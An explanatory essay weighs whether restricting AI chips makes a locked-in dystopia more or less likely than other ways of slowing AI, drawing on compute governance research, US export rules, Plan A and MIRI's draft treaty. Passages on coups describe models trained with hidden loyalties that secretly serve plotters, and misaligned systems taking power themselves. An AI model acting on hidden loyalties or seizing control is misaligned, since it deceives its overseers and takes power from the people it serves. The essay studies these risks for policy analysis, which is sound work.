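# Would restricting AI chips make a dystopia more or less likely than other ways of slowing AI?

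## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Companies train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems on specialised processors, known as AI chips, which they install by the tens of thousands in large data centres. Governments already treat these chips as a strategic good. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of the most advanced ones to Chinese organisations, and both it and the European Union subsidise chip factories at home. Some people who think AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe want to go further and slow it by limiting the number of chips, recording where each one is, or building in a way to switch them off. Any such rule is a hardware restriction, or chip control. The main objection to these rules is that whoever administered them would have power over a technology on which economies and armies may come to depend, and might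 never give it up.

David Schneider-Joseph makes the strongest version of the objection in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*. He blogs as thedavidsj and says he played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls. Schneider-Joseph argues that whoever ran controls on the world's AI computing power would necessarily have great power, because the controls would have to be severe and the resource is so important. He thinks this creates a substantial risk of "a permanent authoritarian society", and that the risk is greater while democracies are backsliding. He guesses that the controls would create significantly more danger than they removed.

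Scott Alexander took the other side in July 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He was defending Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for a limit on AI, with the United States and China able to check each other's compliance. In his view, registering and inspecting chip factories and data centres is ordinary industrial regulation, much like American controls on addictive medicines, and would have little effect on the balance between freedom and oppression. He thinks an unrestrained race is more likely to lead to dictatorship.

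Schneider-Joseph and Alexander could both be right, each about a different regime. Schneider-Joseph objects to severe control of the world's chip supply, but he accepts some export controls and some rules requiring sellers to know their customers. Alexander defends one particular package, Plan A. But Plan A is not obviously a mild form of control, since it would eventually let either the US or China halt the chips at any time.

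### Dystopia, extinction and takeover

Answering the question requires a stricter definition of "dystopia" than everyday use, which covers all sorts of bleak or merely intrusive arrangements. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes, which destroy humanity's long-term potential, by what becomes permanent. Extinction leaves a world without humans, and unrecoverable collapse leaves a world without civilisation. An unrecoverable dystopia is "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". Lock-in here means that the people living under a state of affairs can no longer reverse it.

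Ord then sorts unrecoverable dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them, and the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives an example of each type in its entry on the subject. In an enforced dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. North Korea is arguably an example limited to one country. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the system, but no one can escape it by acting alone. The entry borrows a thought experiment from Alexander in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and join in killing anyone who breaks either rule, so all the citizens uphold a system they hate. In a desired dystopia, most people want the system even though it is terrible. The entry's example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a dazzling civilisation that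 had handed everything over to digital minds, none of which was conscious, so that nobody was left for whom life could go well or badly.

The debate over chip restrictions is almost entirely about enforced dystopias. Schneider-Joseph fears that the controls could lead to one, while Plan A warns that the AI race could. Undesired dystopias are only slightly relevant, because the race has the same structure as the society of electric shocks, in that each company or state may prefer a slower pace but be unable to slow down alone. Desired dystopias raise questions about consciousness and value that chip rules aren't meant to address.

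Ord's concept is also too broad for this question. It measures how much value a future lacks, so which futures count as dystopias depends on one's moral theory. According to the EA Forum entry, a classical utilitarian might count a world in which everybody permanently enjoyed the life of today's most privileged citizens, because so much more was attainable. Neither camp uses the word that way. A political definition fits the argument better: a dystopia is a lasting future in which people survive but most have lost their freedom or any say in how they are governed. This excludes a cruel government that falls after ten years, as well as permanent and burdensome inspections of a few dozen chip companies. Power concentration, in which a person, company or state gains far more control than others can check, is a step towards dystopia that people may still be able to undo.

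AI takeover is a different danger, in which AI systems permanently take control from humans. The AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, separates the two, ending in takeover in one branch and human dictatorship in the other. The distinction matters for policy because a measure can lower one risk while raising the other. Slowing AI might give researchers time to prevent a takeover but also give some official the means to become a dictator. The two categories overlap, because people who survived a takeover and lived under machines they could not overrule would be in a dystopia by the definition above. Adding the two probabilities would therefore count that outcome twice.

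Many advocates of slowing AI treat extinction as the worst possible outcome, but Schneider-Joseph writes that a locked-in tyranny could plausibly be worse than no future at all, given the suffering it might contain. A reader who agrees will refuse to accept a small increase in the risk of dystopia even for a fairly large reduction in extinction risk, whatever the facts about chips are.

### Chips, compute and FLOP

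AI chips are a narrow class, not found in phones or laptops. Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher, says in the interview *On the compute governance era and what has to come after* that the chips in tanks and rockets are closer to the one in a washing machine than to those that train AI. A typical AI chip is Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor that Alexander prices at $40,000.

Compute is the computing power that AI chips supply. Developers use it for training and inference. Training builds a model, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A program feeds the model data, measures how wrong its predictions are, shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Inference means running the finished model, with its parameters fixed, to answer users or do work.

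The unit for all this is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication. Analysts measure a training run by its total FLOP and a chip by how many it performs per second. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, for example, required developers to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An H100 performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> a second in the number format common for training. If it achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, the time one chip would need to reach the threshold is

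10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup> per second) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> seconds,

or almost 8,000 years. A cluster of 20,000 such chips, a size that Amazon's cloud business had announced by early 2024, would finish in under five months. It would also draw more than 25 megawatts before anyone counted the cooling. So whoever trains a leading model needs a great many chips working together, and this is what gives a regulator something to find.

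Developers have bought compute on this scale because it reliably makes models better. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, doubling about every six months. The compute a dollar buys doubled only about every two years, so most of the growth came from spending more on larger clusters.

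A training run is one large job, usually in one place. Inference uses most of the world's AI compute in total (Amazon put it at 90 per cent of its own AI workload, in an estimate that Sastry and colleagues cite), but a single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips. Rules aimed at big clusters can therefore reach training and mass deployment, but they will mostly miss someone secretly running a stolen copy or an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Because they reach mass deployment, these rules also affect how far a government could use AI for repression. A government that wanted AI to read all its citizens' messages would need inference on a huge scale, so its ability to do this would depend on who controlled the chips.

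### Why compute is the input that governments can reach

AI development depends on compute, data, algorithms and human talent. Sastry and colleagues single out compute because it has four properties that the other inputs lack or share only in part.

Large AI data centres are detectable because of their size. One can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and its builders must apply for permits and a power supply. But satellites cannot see into a hall hidden underground or inside another factory, and an inspector who finds the building still does not know what the computers are doing. Finding that out requires asking the owner to monitor customers, which is when privacy becomes a concern.

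Something is excludable if someone can keep others from using it. Computation is excludable because a person must own or rent chips to get it, and whoever holds the chips can always disconnect a user. Ideas are much harder to withhold once they are public. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the encryption algorithm RSA.

Officials can also quantify compute by counting chips and measuring their speed, memory and connections to one another. Analysts can compare different chip models in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one H100. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much talent a laboratory employs.

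The last property is a concentrated supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by United Nations scientific advisers. To print the finest circuit patterns, TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML builds. A rule that binds a few firms can therefore affect nearly every advanced chip in the world.

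The ratings that Sastry and colleagues give to each input, and to the finished model, make the contrast plain:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

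These judgements come from people who favour exploring compute governance, and may become less true over time. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, published in 2026 by Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, rejects the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint, citing a growing grey market and developers' success in adapting their algorithms. Some dangerous systems also need little compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which surpassed humans at predicting protein shapes with about a hundredth of the compute used for a model like GPT-4.

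None of the four properties depends on who is governing, so chip controls could also contribute to a dystopia. A regulator who can find, count and withhold chips to stop a reckless training run can also withhold them from a political opponent. Heim and colleagues acknowledge this, calling compute governance a "double-edged sword" and warning that it could entrench authoritarian regimes. A defender of chip controls therefore cannot argue both that they would be effective and that they would confer no power worth abusing. The defence has to rest on how narrow the controls are and who can check the people running them.

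### A restriction compared with what?

Schneider-Joseph begins with an argument he often hears: the world can either accept AI's current pace and a large risk of catastrophe, or slow down and suffer only a trivial delay. He replies that the downsides of slowing down depend on the mechanism used. Alexander objects that critics treat any risk from Plan A as disqualifying but never assess the risks of the race they would leave running. He says anyone who rejects the plan owes an account of the alternative. Both men object to comparing a real option with an imaginary one that carries no risk.

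Whether a chip restriction makes dystopia more or less likely depends on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose, using invented figures, that a restriction has a 5 per cent chance of ending in dystopia. Compared with a world without risk, it adds five percentage points of danger. Compared with an unrestrained race that has an 8 per cent chance, the same restriction removes three points. Compared with a set of rules on AI developers that slows AI just as much and has a 2 per cent chance, it adds three.

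The comparison must also be between policies as governments would probably enact them, rather than as their designers hope. Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models but require companies to publish the research behind their systems, so that others could build equivalents. Alexander acknowledges that a less idealistic government might enact the ban but not the publication requirement. The alternative should be judged just as realistically, and it already includes some chip rules. By Alexander's account, the Trump administration imposed customer checks and security requirements on some chip exports in January 2026, with little public comment.

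Anyone judging a proposal to restrict chips then has to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

1. How likely is a dystopia if governments add no new restrictions?
2. What would the restriction actually control: the manufacture of chips, their sale, their location, or the work they do?
3. Whom would inspectors have to watch in order to enforce it?
4. Who could turn the controls to their own ends, and what would stop them?
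5. How long would a fixed limit on chips hold AI back, given that algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute each year?
6. Could rules on AI developers, or pauses that developers adopt voluntarily, slow AI as much with less danger to freedom?
7. Would open-weight models combined with stronger defences against misuse protect people better than any attempt at slowing?
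8. Would a single AI project, or a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage one another's projects, concentrate power more than chip controls do?
9. With all of these risks on one scale, which option comes out ahead, and does the answer survive a change in how bad one takes dystopia to be compared with extinction?

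## Estimate the chance of dystopia without new restrictions

Without new restrictions, AI could lead to a dystopia in several ways. A few people could use it to seize a government. One company or country could grow so much richer than the rest that no one could refuse its demands. Or people could gradually lose their influence as AI took over their work, without anyone planning it. All of these depend on AI doing work that now takes large numbers of people, and any of them would be permanent only if the resulting regime could withstand the forces that have ended past dictatorships.

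### Taking power with few helpers

Anyone who wants to overthrow a government today needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep the ministries running, and any of them may refuse. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone inside an AI company could train hidden loyalties into its models. Or a small group could keep the best systems to itself, which would give it abilities in strategy, weapons design or hacking that nobody else could match.

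In *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar adds that a country or company far ahead in hacking might break into many military AI systems at once and either disable them or use them for a coup. Hidden loyalties seem the hardest danger to rule out. A disloyal model would do its job well while secretly serving someone else. Later models might share the loyalty, and outsiders with weaker AI might be unable to detect it. The plotters would not need to control the whole army. Hadshar points out that a few battalions have sometimes carried out a coup with no technological advantage, by persuading other forces not to intervene.

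There are good reasons to doubt this would work. Mature democracies almost never suffer coups. Armies will probably be cautious about giving weapons to autonomous systems, and a plotter who suspected his AI might turn on him would have a reason to hold back. Hadshar accepts these points, but worries that a war or an arms race would push generals to hand over weapons sooner. She also accepts that plotters who captured one government, even the most powerful, would still be far from making all the important decisions in the world.

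In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote Plan A, explained why he fears AI more than earlier weapons. He argued that a president could not use a nuclear arsenal to become dictator at home, because threatening to bomb the country's own cities would not help win votes. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work, would be as useful in domestic politics as in war.

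According to a LessWrong forum comment on *AI-enabled coups*, plotters who relied on AI to seize power could not easily use people to supervise it at the same time. This would make it very easy for misaligned systems, those with goals their makers did not intend, to take power themselves. If so, some attempted human coups would end as AI takeovers.

### Outgrowing everyone else

No country now earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. In a scenario Hadshar describes, the first country or company to automate AI research might set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. It could then monopolise the most valuable technology in the world. If it kept growing faster than everyone else, it could end up with over 99 per cent of all resources.

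Suppose a country starts with a quarter of world output and doubles its economy every year, while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. The ratio of its output to everyone else's would start at 1 to 3 and grow by a factor of about 1.94 (2 ÷ 1.03) each year, passing 99 to 1 in the ninth year. But if the others matched its growth rate after two years, its share would stop at about 56 per cent. Yearly doubling is far outside historical experience, but it is within what people in this debate expect, since governments in Plan A's scenario cap growth at that rate. The assumption that the country would keep outgrowing the others for almost nine years is more doubtful.

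Nick Bostrom had suggested that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might use it to subjugate the rest. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that modern communications made it "highly implausible" that the first mover could keep its monopoly for long enough. His argument applies better to ideas than to hardware, since a rival that stole a training method would still need the chips to use it.

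A country or company could outgrow the rest of the world without creating a dictatorship. If a democracy did so, its citizens would keep their votes, but foreigners would have little say over decisions that governed their lives. The outcome would be a dystopia for nearly everyone if the winner were already an autocracy or a company that had replaced most of its staff with AI, or if a small group later took control of the winner.

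### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if nobody tried to take it from them. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot function without human work and thought. For over a century, about 60 per cent of American GDP has gone to labour. Consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of GDP, and people have money to spend mainly because someone needs their work.

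Now suppose AI does that work better and more cheaply. Companies that keep humans in charge lose business to those that don't. Workers can no longer gain much by striking, and most households lose their main source of income. Families and firms invest less in human skills, which makes the next round of automation easier. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Companies that gain from automation can spend some of their new wealth lobbying for more automation. Each change weakens the institutions that people might have used to resist the others.

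In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may live well on dividends or state payments while the economy shifts to purposes that have little to do with them. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become unaffordable. The milder version could be comfortable and still be a dystopia by the political definition, since most people would have lost any say in how they were governed. It may also be hard to notice. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hadshar imagined elections that went on as usual and were won by whoever offered the best material benefits, while a handful of oligarchs secretly decided foreign policy and investment.

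The dependence is real, but this argument rests on strong assumptions about how completely AI will replace people. The steady labour share is evidence that workers have adapted to every earlier wave of machinery. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines automated narrow tasks, so people could move to more complex ones, whereas AI might compete across nearly all mental work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises their scenario, and others like it, for assuming that AI will progress without interruption. If progress stalled while companies still needed millions of workers, those workers would keep their bargaining power. Voters could also demand a share of the proceeds while they still had the power to insist on it.

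A state too weak to govern is also a danger, as Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier argue in their 2025 paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. They borrow from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson the idea that liberty survives in a narrow corridor, where state and society are each strong enough to check the other. AI could push a country out of the corridor by giving the state overwhelming powers of surveillance and control, or by giving private groups so much capability that the state loses its authority. So neither leaving AI alone nor giving the government every new power is enough to keep a country in the corridor.

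### What could make a dictatorship last

Even the most successful totalitarian regimes have rarely survived more than a few decades, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024). Stephen Clare's *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an 80,000 Hours profile from the same year, attributes their falls to some combination of foreign enemies, resistance at home and trouble over succession. The Nazis lost a war after 12 years in power. The Soviet Union collapsed a few years after a reformer, Mikhail Gorbachev, took charge.

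Caplan thinks succession was the main reason totalitarian regimes softened. Stalin and Mao ruled for decades without facing a serious internal threat, and change came only when less committed people replaced them. He thinks senior officials stopped believing in their system because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could close its borders, as North Korea did, but then it could not borrow ideas and would fall behind its rivals. On this account, a world ruled by one totalitarian state, or divided among several, would be much more stable than the twentieth century, because nobody could see a better society elsewhere.

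Caplan did not expect surveillance to help these regimes much, because jailing a few thousand dissidents a year had been enough to keep a nation afraid. The people who brought the regimes down were secret sceptics within the ruling party, and cameras would not expose them. He worried more about brain scans that could reveal their doubts and drugs that could keep a dictator alive.

The best evidence from AI already in use concerns protest. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, compared 9,267 episodes of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. Local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area. Weather that makes people more likely to protest led to less unrest in places that had already invested heavily in the technology than it did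 elsewhere. The companies that won the contracts also went on to develop more software, for commercial customers as well as the state. So AI seems to have helped an existing autocracy limit protest, and the government's spending seems to have helped the AI industry. The weather test is indirect, and the study covers a country that was already authoritarian. It can't show whether such technology would turn a democracy into a dictatorship, or help a dictatorship survive a change of leader.

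More advanced AI might help with succession too. Clare suggests that a ruler could put an AI system in charge of the army, the police and the country's cyber defences, with orders to keep pursuing his goals after his death. The regime could keep many copies of the system and use error-correcting software to stop the system's goals from drifting. If AI also did most of the administration, few human officials would be left to lose faith and press for reform. A closed country whose AI did its scientific research might no longer fall behind, so it would not face the choice Caplan described between stagnation and contact with foreigners. Hadshar observes that ordinary people would have little leverage, because a regime with automated factories and an automated army could ignore a strike and put down an uprising.

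All this assumes that the AI would obey the dictator for centuries. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that, and Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn against the people who made them. A dictator who trusted them too early might lose power to them. Technology can also work against a regime. Some of Orwell's critics pointed out that fax machines and photocopiers helped people behind the Iron Curtain learn about the outside world and organise.

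### The published estimates

Few people have put an explicit number on lasting totalitarianism. The two main estimates measure different things:

| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan, 2008 | A world totalitarian government that lasts at least 1,000 years | Emerges within 1,000 years | 5% |
| Caplan, if the number of countries does not fall | The same | The same | 0.1% |
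| Caplan, if only one country remains | The same | The same | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, 2024 | A leader or group gains a decisive advantage and entrenches its rule | Roughly the next century | 0.3% |

Caplan called his 5 per cent figure guesswork, and offered it because an explicit probability is easier to argue with than the word "serious". The figure depends mainly on how likely the world is to unite under one government, and little on AI. When he appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host described him as pretty sceptical that AI would bring extreme, rapid change. He gave a single world government a 25 per cent chance of turning into lasting totalitarianism, so for his total to be 5 per cent, he must have thought such a government at most 20 per cent likely.

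His estimate is also awkward to use as a baseline. Caplan thought fear of global catastrophes, including environmental ones, might persuade countries to unite, and he described "overblown doomsday worries" as an especially frightening route to tyranny. His 5 per cent therefore includes some risk from measures against other dangers. 80,000 Hours likewise says stable totalitarianism could arise from international institutions that grow stronger to manage global risks. Treating either number as the risk without chip controls, then adding a risk for the controls, would count part of the controls' risk twice.

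Clare's figure for 80,000 Hours is the product of three guesses. He gives a 25 per cent chance that technology will make permanent rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that someone will then try to establish it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt will succeed:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.003, or about 0.3 per cent.

He says he is very uncertain about all three. The last is low partly because he expects other countries to resist. David Althaus, writing on the EA Forum, reported the profile's estimate as about 1 in 30,000, although the profile now gives 1 in 330. Reading 0.003 as a percentage would produce this roughly hundredfold gap. Either way, the gap suggests that people hold such numbers with little conviction. Althaus put a considerably higher probability on a totalitarian regime controlling a significant fraction of humanity's future, but admitted that he hadn't thought much about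 it.

Reasonable people could choose inputs that give very different results. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years might raise the first guess to 90 per cent. That change alone raises the total to about 1 per cent. If that person also thinks an attempt has a 50 per cent chance of happening and a 20 per cent chance of succeeding, the total is 9 per cent. A sceptic who sees only a 5 per cent chance that AI will make permanent rule possible, and keeps Clare's other figures, gets 0.06 per cent.

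There are reasons to doubt that a dystopia is likely. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would give courts, legislatures and rival firms time to adjust. Hadshar gives similar reasons why power might stay distributed. Automated AI research might yield only a small burst of progress, competition might keep good models in many hands, and people who hold power now will fight to keep it. She still considers the probability of extreme concentration high enough to be very concerning.

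The slow spread of AI is reassuring only if the most advanced systems also improve slowly. If AI companies automated their own research long before everyone else's work, a small group would have vastly better tools than the public. Kokotajlo fears this order of events and wishes the companies would automate their own jobs last. The sceptics' case is therefore strongest against gradual disempowerment, which requires AI throughout the economy, and weaker against a coup by people with exclusive access to the best systems.

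Clare's formula also leaves out anything that happens without someone trying to entrench their rule, so it misses most of what Kulveit and colleagues describe. They explain a mechanism but give no probability. Kokotajlo's rough 15 per cent for "total catastrophe" even under Plan A can't supply one, because it includes outcomes other than dystopia. Estimates from under 0.1 per cent to about 10 per cent are defensible for the chance of deliberate, lasting dictatorship this century. Gradual disempowerment adds a further risk that nobody has measured, and it could be larger than the risk of deliberate dictatorship.

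## Establish what a hardware restriction would control

People use the term "chip controls" for policies that have little in common. The United States restricts chip sales to its rivals but does not limit how many chips its own companies may use. Plan A would put nearly all the world's AI chips under joint American and Chinese inspection while letting AI advance at an agreed pace. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, would stop almost all progress until someone worked out how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

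### Export controls

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander lists five duties that he says the Trump administration "quietly enacted" in January 2026, and argues from them that people already live with rules much like Plan A's. The duties come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). This bureau runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, and its rule covers sales to China and Macau of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, the successor to the H100. The text supports Alexander's list in outline but is narrower on most points:

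| Alexander's version | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Chipmakers run bank-style identity checks on customers | The exporter confirms that no military, weapons-related or blacklisted party is involved, and lists intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places |
| Customers run the same checks on their own customers | The exporter submits the buyer's description of how it will keep barred parties from using the chips remotely |
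| Customers promise not to disclose models trained on the chips without informing the government | Buyers that rent out computing power may not pass a model's parameters to an undisclosed user without the bureau's permission |
| Chipmakers vouch for the physical security of their customers' customers | The exporter describes physical security at the final buyer's site |
| A laboratory tests all the chips | An independent American laboratory reviews every shipment, but may test a representative sample |

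Alexander knows that these duties were part of a scheme to sell chips to China, which he thinks foolish, but this makes them a weaker precedent than he allows. The rule loosened the controls. Officials had previously refused applications to sell such chips to China by default, but the rule let them judge each case on its merits if the exporter met the conditions. The bureau expected about 100 more applications a year. A chipmaker supplying an American data centre owed none of these duties, so the rule is little evidence of how Americans would fare if the government registered and inspected every large data centre in the country.

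The rule also did not limit the world's supply of chips. One condition capped the total computing power of each chip model sold to China at half of what its maker had sold for use in the United States. A company that had sold a million H200s in the United States could therefore ship up to 500,000 to China, and more as its American sales grew.

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been able to rent them from data centres in other countries. A stricter rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will give a company based in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing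 performance", the bureau's measure of computing power. An H100 scores 15,840, so this is roughly 750 of them. Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if a data centre starts serving such a customer. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm Katten, adds that regulators will presume a supplier knows of a forbidden use if the data centre refuses to provide information about its customers.

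American officials are therefore starting to control what chips do after their sale, although they rely on companies' records and have no inspectors in data centres. Congress may soon add tracking through the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require advanced chips sent abroad to carry a location tracker or come under some form of inventory monitoring. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (2026) reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but that same week Nvidia announced that it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software,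 which can report processors' locations for government audits.

The same package includes two other measures. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Match Act would press allies to stop selling China chipmaking machines, and let Washington impose the controls on foreign companies if negotiation failed. Neither would set a limit on AI development in the United States.

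The argument for slowing only one side is that it matters who gets powerful AI first. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made this case in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to build a lead by scaling up quickly and denying their adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition could then offer other countries a share in the benefits if they supported its efforts to promote democracy. This reasoning is strong if the main danger is an existing autocracy using superior AI to dominate everyone else. A longer lead could also allow more time for caution. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains MIRI's draft treaty, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in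 around six months.

But a company with a longer lead may keep racing, because no export rule obliges it to slow down. And denying chips to China does not stop a president or chief executive in the leading democracy from using AI to seize power there. Scher and colleagues reject the strategy because they think nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, and that it would therefore be a catastrophe whichever country built it.

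### Plan A's rising ceiling

Plan A is meant to work even if the United States and China each expect the other to cheat. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of its text but is not listed as an author, describes the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The two governments would start with new chips by telling the few firms that design or make them, such as Nvidia, Huawei, TSMC and China's SMIC, to supply only licensed customers. Inspectors from both countries would check that the firms complied.

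Next, investigators would look for the chips already in use. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records from Nvidia and TSMC would help trace the rest. Plan A estimates that investigators would find 98.5 per cent of the chips. That figure comes from a model, and *Additional research for Plan A* says members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain. Even a small share of hidden chips would matter more as algorithms improved.

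Governments would then move the chips into licensed data centres, which Plan A calls whitesites. Each country could send auditors into the other's sites to install monitoring equipment and check that nobody tampered with it. Sites that trained models would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove that they were running the code they claimed to run. The chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that let either country stop them at any time, and cruder switches would do this until the software was ready. Alexander's comparison with controls on addictive medicines doesn't extend to this power, since inspectors can visit a pharmacy but no foreign government can shut it remotely.

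The deal is meant to put a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it on a schedule. From the early 2030s, existing companies would train better models inside the monitored sites, and the US and China would raise the limit together. In the mid-2030s, the two countries would pause when AI reached about the level of the most brilliant humans. They would keep these systems inside secure data centres and use them to work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Alexander says this stage would take about ten years, but the scenario itself is quicker. According to the AI Futures Project's announcement, superintelligence arrives in 2040 in the scenario, ten years later than it would have without the deal.

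The paper argues against a longer pause mainly because the agreement could collapse. Alexander notes that the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. He thinks a fifty-year pause would probably end with the two countries racing again.

Plan A would also control knowledge. Its ban on training new open-weight models would start after 2030, and it expects a duty to publish research to keep the technology widely spread. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. If that happened, no company would be far enough ahead to dictate to the others.

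Readers debated the risks of publishing AI research in the comments on the project's announcement. One argued that if researchers kept sharing ideas freely, somebody would probably publish a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, making control of giant data centres useless. He wanted to confine advanced research to people with security clearance, with Chinese officials always present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another replied that both governments would then learn of any such method and could run it in secret. A member of the project's team answered that limiting what researchers may say would also make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI had become. Plan A includes measures to slow algorithmic progress but does not forbid researchers to exchange ideas. Plan S, a stricter version in the same document, is meant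 to delay superintelligence for longer.

The chip rules are only part of the plan. AI-driven growth could let one country outgrow another, or give someone the means to make new weapons, so governments would confine the fastest growth to special economic zones that all parties could monitor. Around 2040, once people were very sure that AI systems were aligned, they would give those systems the final say over matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons, while elected and party leaders kept control of everyday policy. Other countries would receive data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but almost no vote. Alexander calls the chip rules, such as registering factories, ordinary regulation, but they are the most ordinary part of the plan, and a reader who accepts his argument for them could still reject the rest.

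### MIRI's near-total halt

Scher and colleagues' draft for MIRI is much stricter. It would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold at which President Biden's order required developers to notify the government. By mid-2025, companies had already trained 50 to 100 models with more compute than that. Developers could keep running those models, so people would not lose services like ChatGPT, but any further training would be limited to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

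Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need permission. The developer would have to submit the training code, give inspectors supervised access to the data, and use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. Training runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would remain unregulated. Officials could make exceptions for uses they judged safe, including self-driving cars and medical technology.

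To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. They would update their registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues chose the number partly because of how long a cluster that size would take to break the rules. Using a low-precision number format at half of its maximum speed, each H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and 16 of them perform 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>:

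10<sup>22</sup> ÷ (1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> per second) = 6.3 × 10<sup>5</sup> seconds, or about a week.

Reaching 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take a hundred times as long, or two years. An unregistered cluster could therefore do small training runs but would be impractically slow for a banned run. The American rule on remote access is far more permissive. A Chinese company that rented just under 750 H100s could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in under six weeks, even at 40 per cent of the chips' ordinary training speed.

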